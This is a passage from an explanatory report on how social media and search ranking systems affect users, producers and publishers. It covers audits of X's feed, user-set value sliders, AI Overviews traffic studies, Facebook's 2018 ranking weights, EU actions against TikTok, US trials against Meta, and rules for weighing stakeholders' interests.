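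The explanation fits the figures but rests on little data. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. They took the weight of replies from Twitter's 2023 code, and X may have changed that weight by the autumn of 2024. Epstein and colleagues themselves say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, which helped fund the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the engagement it recorded.

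In a second sample, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the gap between the parties seems real. It could arise even if X treats both parties the same, because a ranking that promotes tradition and obedience to rules in everybody's feed would suit whichever party cares more about those values.

### Why wishes and behaviour differ

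The YouGov survey *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered a YouGov survey in August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. But people may also use a ranked feed heavily because they already like it. Sky TG24 also reports that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, so any age difference between heavy users and other users could explain part of the pattern. Following the same people over several years would help separate these explanations.

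Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. In an older survey, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, people rated each kind of feed separately, and 76% rated chronological order good or very good, while 48% said the same of algorithmic order. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have approved of both, which a question that made them choose one would not have shown.

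About three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's ranked feed beforehand. This may reflect a different preference, but the ranked feed was the default, so the group includes people who like the ranking, people who don't mind it and people who don't know they have a choice.

Clicks are an ambiguous sign of what people want, because someone may click on a shocking headline out of habit or curiosity and regret it a minute later. People answering surveys have time to think, but they may describe the person they would like to be.

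Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who use social media for news. In a survey, 34 of the 38 people who passed the initial checks said they wanted one kind of content but chose another. The researchers interviewed some of these people and analysed 20 of the interviews. Participants said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, which they blamed on feeds that put engagement first.

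The interviewees then built a feed for a fictional person. They chose more reliable sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The researchers used a fictional person so that the interviewees would feel less need to make themselves look good. However, people may pick better sources for someone else than they would read themselves. People are also more comfortable blaming the algorithm than their own habits, so the interviews are better evidence of what these people value than of why they click.

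A 2023 experiment, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But with the second kind, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

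If people act on those intentions, a company that optimizes only for clicks could lose revenue later. Clicks still predict well what someone will choose next, and platforms have enormous numbers of them. Survey answers are much rarer, so platforms use the ones they have to predict how other users would answer, and include the prediction in the ranking score. According to Milli and colleagues, industry experts at a 2024 workshop agreed that using these predictions can help keep users. Engagement still dominates the ranking, partly because it is easier to predict.

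### Feeds ranked by users' own values

Instead of guessing what people want from their clicks, a platform could let them decide. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system in which X users set the ranking themselves. It uses Schwartz's 19 values, each with a slider that runs from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A language model, GPT-4o, scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The ranking score is

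score = (slider for value 1 × post's score for value 1) + (slider for value 2 × post's score for value 2) + …

For example, someone might give caring a weight of 1, wealth a weight of −0.5 and everything else a weight of 0. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth then gets a total of 4 − 1 = 3. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than an individual rater's scores did (1.07 points).

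In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed side by side. One kept X's order, and the other put posts that expressed one of the person's most important values first. Participants identified the reordered version in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could easily recognise feeds that promoted caring, but not feeds that promoted avoiding upsetting other people.

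In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several. Recognition did not clearly fall further as people changed still more sliders. An earlier system, *Alexandria* (2025), offered 78 values, and users could express what they wanted more precisely with the full list. More sliders may therefore help people express what they want but make it harder for them to tell whether their feed reflects it.

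When participants could use all 19 sliders, their settings correlated with their answers to a personal values questionnaire at only 0.39 on average. People evidently don't want a feed that simply mirrors their values. A person may care deeply about nature and still use X for football. The mismatch with personal values in Epstein and colleagues' audit is therefore not a direct measure of how badly X serves people.

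The post order that participants created was almost unrelated to X's (a correlation of 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values people want to see. But X's ranker had already selected these posts from a much larger supply, so the comparison does not cover the posts X left out. Recognising a feed is also different from preferring it, and the experiments did not test whether people would still like their settings after a month.

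The study also shows why an audit needs a baseline. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in participants' ranked feeds, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as support for the idea that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. But they had no chronological feed for comparison, and people may just post a lot about having fun. Epstein and colleagues, who had a baseline, found that X gave the largest boost to a group of values that includes tradition and security. The boost for the group that includes novelty was about a quarter as large.

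Sliders could also make feeds more one-sided, as ranking posts by what users said they wanted did on Twitter. Epstein told Stanford HAI that such a tool might mostly echo people's tastes. He and his colleagues also suggest ranking posts by values that people share across political divides.

### How ranking changes what people post

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that rankings also affect what people post, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. A ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and the people who post learn which kinds of messages get one. Over time, this changes the supply of posts for everyone, including users who never see the ranked feed. A ranking could therefore do serious damage even if experiments find that it does not change the views of individual readers.

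Political scientist Kevin Munger made a similar argument about the 2020 Meta experiments. He expects the influence of audience feedback on producers to be by far the largest effect of social media. In his view, looking for changes in individual users is a habit left over from research on broadcasting.

An audit can easily miss such an effect. Suppose 20% of posts are hostile and the ranking gives each hostile post 20% more views than other posts. Hostile posts then make up 20% of a chronological feed and 23% of a ranked one. If producers follow their audience completely, so that each month's mix of new posts matches the previous month's mix of views, the ratio of hostile to other posts grows by 20% a month. The last column shows what happens if producers respond much more weakly and the ratio grows by only 2% a month.

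| Share of hostile posts | At the start | After a year, strong response | After a year, weak response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20.0% | 69.0% | 24.1% |
| Ranked feed | 23.1% | 72.8% | 27.6% |
| Difference found by an audit | 3.1 points | 3.8 points | 3.5 points |

The audit finds almost the same difference in each case, because the changed supply reaches both feeds. Yet the share of hostile posts on the platform has risen by 49 points in one case and 4 in the other. These numbers are invented, and real producers also have opinions, reputations and other audiences that would limit the change. But the example shows that the size of the effect depends almost entirely on how strongly producers respond, which neither Clementson's commentary nor Munger's argument establishes.

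X's labels for posts that push people to reply and publishers' reports about ranking changes both suggest that producers respond to how posts are ranked. To estimate how strongly they respond, researchers could compare what the same accounts post before and after a known change in ranking. They would also need to compare these with similar accounts that the change did not affect, since an election or a war also changes what people post.

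Producers' responses to a ranking are weak evidence of what they want from it. A musician may write shorter songs because a recommender favours them, but still prefer one that does not favour short songs. Sellers may pay for promotion only because their competitors do. As with users, researchers would have to ask producers what they want, and the answers would probably differ between those who already have an audience and those trying to find one.

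### AI answers in search results

News publishers have an obvious interest in how search engines work, because many of their readers arrive through search and advertising pays for much of their output. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that appear at the top of many results pages. If the summary answers the question, the reader has less reason to visit the sites it draws on.

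*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing records from 900 US adults. When Google's results page included a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They also clicked less overall and ended their browsing session more often than when there was no summary. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because Google decides which searches get one and may choose the kinds of questions that would have led to few clicks anyway.

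*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a randomized field experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Searches that ended without a click rose by 33%, and users were no more satisfied with the summaries than without them. Because the experiment was randomized, it is the best evidence that the summaries themselves take visits away from websites.

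The effect on a whole site depends on how many of its potential readers see an AI summary. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper which found that AI Overviews had reduced visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the paper's measure of visits. The trade group Digital Content Next surveyed premium publishers in mid-2025 and found that their visits from Google search had fallen by a median of 10% from a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise.

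These figures are compatible with the experiment. If the 38% applies only to searches with a summary, a site whose readers see summaries in a quarter of their searches would lose about 10% of its visits from Google.

Some publishers have lost much more. The media company Ziff Davis said its visits from Google's unpaid results had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). AI Overviews could explain the whole drop only if nearly every search that could lead to one of the company's sites showed an AI summary. Other causes probably contributed, such as lower search rankings or readers asking chatbots instead.

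Results for individual sites vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*, reports on five sites examined by Glenn Gabe, a search consultant. Daily clicks fell from 750 to 400 at one French site and from about 80 to 25 at another, but two of the five sites held steady. Rijo asks whether such data can prove that AI Overviews were responsible. A fall after they arrived suggests that they were, but a site can also lose visits because of the season, a competitor or an unrelated change in Google's ranking.

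*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which one site opted out of Google's AI features. From the change in its visits, the site estimated that these features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. This is compatible with the 1% from the browsing records, because the 1% is a share of people's visits to summaries, most of which led to no click on a source, and the 21% is a share of the clicks that one site received.

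The site's ordinary listings may also have gained clicks after it opted out. If so, some of the people who had arrived through the AI features would have come anyway. We also can't tell from one site's opt-out what would happen if every site opted out, because Google can still write the summary from the pages of that site's competitors.

Publishers no longer have to opt out to count clicks from Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reported on 1 December that Google's tool for website owners now lists these clicks. The tool can't show whether AI answers increased or reduced a publisher's visits, because it can't measure how many visits the same searches would have brought without those answers.

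## Company records, court cases and legally required risk reports

Audits record what a feed shows, but not why a company chose a design or what its own tests found. Leaks and lawsuits have made some of that information public, and European law now requires large platforms to report on the risks of their designs. Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the best-documented case.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

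In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and relatives, over videos and news that people watch or read passively. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Facebook also had a commercial reason. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021, from documents copied by former employee Frances Haugen, that the company wanted to reverse a decline in comments and original posts during 2017.

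The *Journal* also published the main weights in the new score:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how the two people were connected. Before that multiplication, a post expected to bring 100 likes and no comments scores 100, while one expected to bring 10 likes and 4 significant comments could score 130 even if the comments were angry.

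Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the new approach had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts did best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. Political parties in several European countries told Facebook that the new approach had pushed them towards more negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

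These complaints concern how producers responded, which experiments on individual users largely miss. The party's staff knew why they had changed their posts, so their account is useful evidence of motive. But a party has a reason to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning, and the 80% figure is the team's estimate. A comparison with what the party posted on other platforms would have been more convincing.

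Facebook later changed several parts of the formula. In 2020, it stopped giving posts about politics and health extra weight for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff proposed extending this change to other subjects, but according to an internal note, Zuckerberg did not want to do so if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, Facebook said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

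The clearest evidence about a single ranking weight concerns Facebook's angry emoji. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that an angry reaction had counted as much as five likes in 2017. Facebook reduced this to four in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. These findings cover only what people saw and did. Results for the original aim were modest. In its tests of the 2018 change, Facebook found slightly more very satisfied users and no difference in general well-being.

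Facebook replied that any ranking formula carries some risk of promoting objectionable content, and that it had a team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesperson said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in some countries had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair reply to the claim that the change caused polarization as a whole, but it does not address the narrower complaint that the weights rewarded divisive posts.

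### The value and limits of internal documents

Internal documents are good evidence of what a company's staff knew, when they knew it, and what reasons they gave each other for a decision. They can also reveal tests that the company never published. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings about Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. One real weakness is that participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. They also gave up the whole service, so the results can't show whether a particular feature was harmful.

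Leaked documents are a selective sample, because Haugen chose what to copy and journalists chose what to report. Safety staff write more about harm than video-quality staff do, so a collection built around safety memos will contain more bad news than the company's records as a whole. A memo may also describe a proposal that managers rejected for good reasons, or a result that a later test contradicted.

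Trials reduce this problem because the other side can add documents and question witnesses. A Meta presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. A New Mexico court cited the presentation, under a defence exhibit number, in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (First Judicial District Court, 2026). But lawyers also choose documents to win a case, and most lawsuits settle before reaching a jury.

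### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and these duties apply even if no one has proved an injury.

| Duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Assess risks (Article 34) | Examine actual or foreseeable harm to matters such as elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact |
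| Reduce risks (Article 35) | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender |
| Undergo audits (Article 37) | Pay an independent organisation to check its compliance every year |
| Give access to data (Article 40) | Provide data to regulators and to approved researchers who study these risks |

The risk assessment must explicitly consider the design of recommender systems. Companies publish the assessments and audits but may remove confidential information.

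Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that platforms do not publish. The Commission's rules give A/B test results as an example, so in principle an outsider could now obtain the kind of result that Haugen made public. A national regulator must approve each request, and companies can object on grounds such as trade secrets. Enforcement began with access to public data, when the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

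The published risk reports rarely connect a specific design choice to a measured outcome. A coalition of European civil society groups reviewed the first round in 2025 and found that the reports concentrated on harmful posts by users and paid too little attention to risks from the platforms' own design. The reports also gave little data for judging whether the safeguards worked. For example, a company can report that it offers a screen-time reminder without reporting how many users dismissed it or whether those who didn't slept longer. The angry-emoji test was more informative because it measured what happened when one weight changed.

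Ionescu and colleagues argue that their framework could help legislators decide which part of a system an obligation applies to and quantify its risks. A dated log of design changes would be particularly useful in a risk report, because an annual average may cover several versions of a ranker. The log would still need test results beside each entry.

### The Commission's findings on TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the act. It was concerned that infinite scroll constantly rewards users with new videos and could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission suggested that TikTok change its design. Otherwise the company could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186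 billion turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would contest them.

According to its February announcement, the Commission used TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to formal questions, along with published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. It criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. These signs are worth monitoring, but on their own they don't show how much of the night-time use infinite scroll causes. TikTok could test this by turning the feature off for a random group of users, but the Commission has not publicly described such a test.

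The European Commission issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on the recommender itself on 6 November. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more videos of that kind the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the Commission concluded that TikTok had neither assessed this risk adequately nor taken effective measures against it.

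Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission alleges that the company did not analyse them properly or introduce suitable safeguards. Officials described the case as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The February and November findings are not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond.

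Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the findings resemble earlier work by Amnesty International. Amnesty's researchers found that the feed could draw children who engaged with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. In the 2023 study, test accounts that showed an interest in mental health received about ten times as many potentially harmful videos on the subject as accounts that did not. This is good evidence that the recommender narrows what it shows, but not of how the videos affect viewers, because the test accounts were not real viewers. Amnesty studied those effects by interviewing young people and bereaved parents, who could describe what happened but could not know what would have happened with a different feed.

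### US trials over design features

In the United States, thousands of individuals, school districts and public bodies are suing social media companies over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) covers most of the main outcomes so far, and the table adds the latest developments.

| Case | Result in 2026 | Position |
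|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found negligence and awarded $6 million in March | Both companies are appealing |
| Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles | Settlements with all four | No verdict |
| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million penalty in March, then a $567 million fund and product changes in August | Meta says it will appeal |
| Other state attorneys general against Meta | Settlements worth up to $18 billion, with product changes | Settled in August |

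The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in early November, when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both teenagers (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). A settlement provides little evidence about causation, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned what Facebook told users about privacy and hate speech.

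#### The Los Angeles verdict

The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing harm to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Their arguments were to follow in later filings.

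Kaley's lawyers argued that features such as autoplay led her to use the platforms longer and less deliberately, and that this worsened her mental health. Meta pointed to her difficult home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause, the Associated Press reported. According to YouTube's figures, she watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for about a minute a day on average. If that figure is right, Shorts is unlikely to have caused much harm, but the figure excludes autoplay on longer videos. The jury gave one answer about each company's negligence, so its verdict doesn't measure the effect of any single feature.

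Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiffs concentrated on features that work the same way whatever a video is about. This affects which design choices get tested in court. A complaint about autoplay can avoid the content of a video, but a complaint that a ranker promoted videos about self-harm is harder to separate from content. Throughout the trial, the companies questioned whether the plaintiffs' claims depended on what users had posted, and the appeal court may have to decide.

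#### New Mexico's two-part case

The jury's $375 million penalty was based on the number of misinformed users, including any who suffered no psychological harm. The jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's law on unfair practices, which has a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

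Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an injury to the community. He concluded that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among teenagers, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*.

The state offered three main kinds of evidence on mental health. Health surveys showed that persistent sadness or hopelessness among older pupils was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013, and that major depressive episodes among young people had more than doubled over about the same period. Doctors described patients who seemed addicted to social media. Internal documents linked Meta's features to how much people used its platforms, including a May 2020 slide with arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.

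The surveys show that teenagers' mental health got worse, but many other things changed over the same decade. Both sides submitted evidence that mental health has many causes, and a National Academies report in the record lists explanations others have proposed for the decline, such as gun violence, poverty and isolation. The First Judicial District Court acknowledged these causes but found that social media was also a cause. The arrows are evidence about time spent, not about depression. They may not hold for long, since Facebook's test of sending only relevant notifications reduced time spent at first but increased it after a year.

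The evidence about contact between adults and minors is more specific. In June 2019, internal tests found that people who followed minors' accounts were recommended similar accounts. According to the same document, 26% of the accounts recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes, belonged to teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" tool was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. This suggests that restricting the tool could prevent many of these connections, unless the adults would find the same children by searching. The tool may also produce 80% of harmless connections, so the figure does not show that it favours dangerous ones.

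#### Changes to the product

According to Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v Meta Matters*, the judge ordered Meta to make the accounts of users under 18 in New Mexico private by default and to stop recommending them to adults they are not connected to. He also limited minors to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, point out that the order has no deadline and that nobody knows how well the measures will protect young people's mental health.

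The judge left Meta's ranking formula unchanged. The blog post *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes the part of the judgment that refuses any relief concerning the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms. The order adds a filter to the contact recommender and limits total use to three hours, but the ranker can still maximise engagement within that limit.

Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general, described in *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), also changes Instagram and Facebook for young users. The changes include a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s, according to *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026). If Meta introduces them in some states before others, researchers could compare teenagers' sleep and mood across states. They would need measurements from before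 the change, including time spent on other companies' apps, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

### What each party has to prove

These cases use different legal standards, so a finding in one can't simply carry over to another.

| Action | What the accuser must establish | Must a particular person have suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The company did not properly assess or reduce a foreseeable risk | No |
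| Unfair practices claim | The company misled people about its product | No |
| Public nuisance claim | The company contributed to an injury to the community | No, but the community must have |
| Negligence claim | The company's carelessness was a substantial factor in the claimant's harm | Yes |

In *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, Zweifel-Keegan compares Meta to a polluting factory or a maker of lead paint. With pollution, too, it is often easier to estimate the number of extra illnesses in a town than to identify which residents would otherwise have been healthy.

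Statistics that justify regulating a feature may not prove that it harmed a particular user. New Mexico had about 195,000 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024. Suppose that a feature raises the share of 200,000 such users who become depressed in a given year from 10% to 12%, or from 20,000 cases to 24,000. A regulator would have good reason to act on the 4,000 extra cases. But only one in six of the depressed users would have become depressed because of the feature, so a claimant with only these statistics could not show that she was probably one of them. She would need evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began, how she used the app at night, and what else was happening in her life.

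A regulator's lower standard of evidence allows it to prevent harm before anyone can measure how many people it affects. It also makes mistakes more likely, because a plausible mechanism may have little effect in practice. For example, if TikTok has to replace infinite scroll with pages and teenagers keep tapping "next", the company will have complied without helping them. The Commission could guard against this by requiring TikTok to test a replacement and report its effects on night-time use and well-being.

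### Proposals for published long-term tests

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommended in *Better Feeds* (2025) that large platforms continuously run long-term holdouts on their recommenders, have independent auditors check the work, and publish the combined results. These holdouts would provide the evidence that most risk reports and trials have lacked. The Institute also wants platforms to disclose the data and weights their recommenders use, and how they measure "long-term user value", meaning how well a service fits what people want for themselves on reflection.

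Surveys add to the expense of keeping an old version running, but large platforms can afford them. A company needs about 17,400 completed surveys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in well-being of 0.03 standard deviations. That is under 0.1% of 45 million, the number of users at which the strictest European duties begin. Smaller services would struggle, which is a reason to exempt them.

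Companies also have reasons to keep their research secret. Detailed results could help competitors copy a product or spammers exploit it, although combined results published after a delay would reveal much less. Legal risk is a more serious obstacle, because a company that has seen Meta's research used against Meta in court may decide not to do such research at all. A law could require the research, but the company could still choose a comparison that is unlikely to find anything. For example, if the old and new versions of a system both rank by engagement, comparing them cannot measure the harm that ranking by engagement causes.

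The hardest choice is what to measure. A company would probably prefer to measure retention, but people may keep using a product out of habit. Satisfaction surveys may miss lost sleep, and a long list of outcomes will usually contain at least one that looks good. Regulators could set a short list in advance and require companies to report every result on it, including results for minors and for the heaviest users.

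Even a well-designed holdout misses most of the effect of producers' responses, such as the Polish party's shift to more negative posts, so an auditor would also have to track what parties and publishers post before and after a major ranking change.

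## Choosing between designs when stakeholders want different things

Published tests would give a company better estimates of what each design does. But even if the company knew every long-term effect, it would still have to decide which design to use when one is better for the company and another is better for its users.

### Three designs with known effects

Suppose a company has to choose one of three designs and knows how each would affect the four main parties over the next five years. It scores every effect from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). The scores are invented.

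| | Company | Users | Producers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Design B | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Design C | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

A company could drop a design without dispute if another design were at least as good for every party and better for at least one. Economists call this a Pareto comparison. It can't rule out any of the three designs here, because A is best for the company, B for users, and C for producers and society.

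The company therefore needs a rule for weighing one party's result against another's. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores with equal weights | 22 | 25 | 27 | C |
| Give the company half the weight and the others a sixth each | 7.00 | 6.83 | 6.50 | A |
| Take the highest company score with society at 5 or more | Excluded | 8 | 6 | B |
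| Take the highest score for the worst-off party | 2 | 5 | 6 | C |

Small differences in the weights can change which design wins. If users, producers and society share the remaining weight equally, C wins while the company's weight is below 40%, B wins between 40% and about 45%, and A wins above that. Two managers who nearly agree about the company's importance, giving it 39% and 46%, would therefore launch C and A respectively.

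### What each rule assumes

Adding scores assumes that a point for the company is worth a fixed number of points for users. Even with equal weights, the winner depends on the scale used for each score. If the company scored its results from 0 to 30, its scores would be 30, 24 and 18, and A would win with a total of 42, against 41 and 39 for the other two, although the designs themselves hadn't changed. A company can express its results in money, but there is no agreed exchange rate between revenue and polarization.

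The worst-off rule compares levels across parties, so using it means assuming that society's 2 under design A is a worse position than users' 4. It counts only the lowest score, so C would still win if B's score for the company were 80. The result also depends on where each scale starts. If the analyst set a lower zero for producers and society, raising all their scores by 2, B would win with a lowest score of 7 to C's 6. The order of the totals would not change.

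In *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues mention this rule, which they call "least misery", as a way to choose one item for a whole group, such as a trip for people travelling together. A company choosing a ranking design is in a similar position, since the same design applies to everyone even if their feeds differ.

The constraint on society's score requires the least comparison between parties, because the analyst only has to know which designs give society a score of at least 5 and which of those the company prefers. But someone has to set the limit, and that requires comparing the parties' interests. The rule selects C if the limit is 6 and A if it is 2. It also gives a design no credit for exceeding the limit.

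*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) discusses another kind of constraint, which limits how much any party may lose compared with a baseline. When the baseline is the current design, this constraint protects whoever does well under that design. Suppose the company currently uses A and no party may lose more than 3 points. This rules out C, because the company would lose 4 points, and B has a higher total than A. If the company currently uses C, the same limit rules out both alternatives, because producers would lose 4 points under B and society would lose 4 under A.

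All of these rules also rely on a single score for each party, which can hide differences within it. B's 7 for users could mean 7 for everyone, or 9 for three-quarters of them and 1 for the rest. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that no party is a single unit, including the company, whose departments may want different things from a recommender.

The formulas behind the scores can favour one side before anyone decides how to weight the scores. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026) describes a recommender with separate formulas for users, items and the platform. The users' formula relies on the estimated chance of a click. The platform's formula compares how much exposure each group of items gets with that group's share of the training data, so a music service that has always neglected small labels could get a good platform score by continuing to do so.

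### Uncertain and delayed effects

Now suppose the company is unsure whether B's score for society is 3 or 7, and thinks both are equally likely. The average is still 5, so B passes if the rule requires an average of at least 5. If the rule requires 90% confidence that society gets at least 5, B fails, and the company has to use C and accept a 6 instead of an 8.

Under equal weights, the same uncertainty doesn't change the choice, because B's average total is still 25. Which errors matter therefore depends on the rule. With the constraint, the company could misjudge its own result from B by a whole point and still make the same choice, but a tiny error in the estimate for society could reverse it.

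This is a reason to test effects that are close to a limit. If a test could show whether B's score for society is 3 or 7, the company would have a 50% chance of being able to use B, which is worth an average of 1 point to it. The company would also benefit from a test that wrongly gave a 7, so someone independent should check the result.

Scores can be wrong by much more than a point or two. Late-night use rose with the sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform, although anyone scoring the reminders in advance would probably have expected it to fall. Luo and colleagues consider the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

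The party that decides to take a risk is often not the one that would suffer from it. If the company launches B and society's score turns out to be 3, the company still gets its score of 8. Fines and damages can shift some of the loss to the company, but only if a regulator or claimant can trace the harm to the design. The company can launch a design gradually and stop if the results are bad, but that helps less with effects that take years to appear or that nobody can undo, such as the closure of a local newspaper.

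A similar conflict arises inside the company when people judge a design over different periods. Suppose a new design lowers the company's score by 3 points in the first year and raises it by 2 points in every later year. The company is 1 point down after two years and 1 point up after three. A manager whose bonus depends on two-year results will reject the design. A musician with little income may not be able to wait even one year to benefit from a fairer recommender. Whoever scores the designs should therefore give the period each score covers, and score the first year separately for any party that cannot survive it.

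### Measuring the effects on more parties

The four columns in the example leave out people whom a design may affect a great deal. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, argue that researchers have evaluated recommenders almost entirely from the user's side. In the multistakeholder evaluation they propose, the evaluators identify everyone affected, ask what each group values, turn the answers into metrics and, if necessary, combine the metrics. They distinguish six classes of stakeholder:

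| Class | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | People who receive recommendations | Listeners on a music service |
| Providers | People who supply the items | Musicians |
| Upstream | People who contribute to the items indirectly | Songwriters who earn royalties |
| Downstream | People affected by what consumers choose | Owners of concert venues |
| System | The organisation that runs the recommender | The streaming company |
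| Third parties | Outsiders with an interest in the results | Agencies that enforce equal treatment in hiring |

#### A metric for musicians

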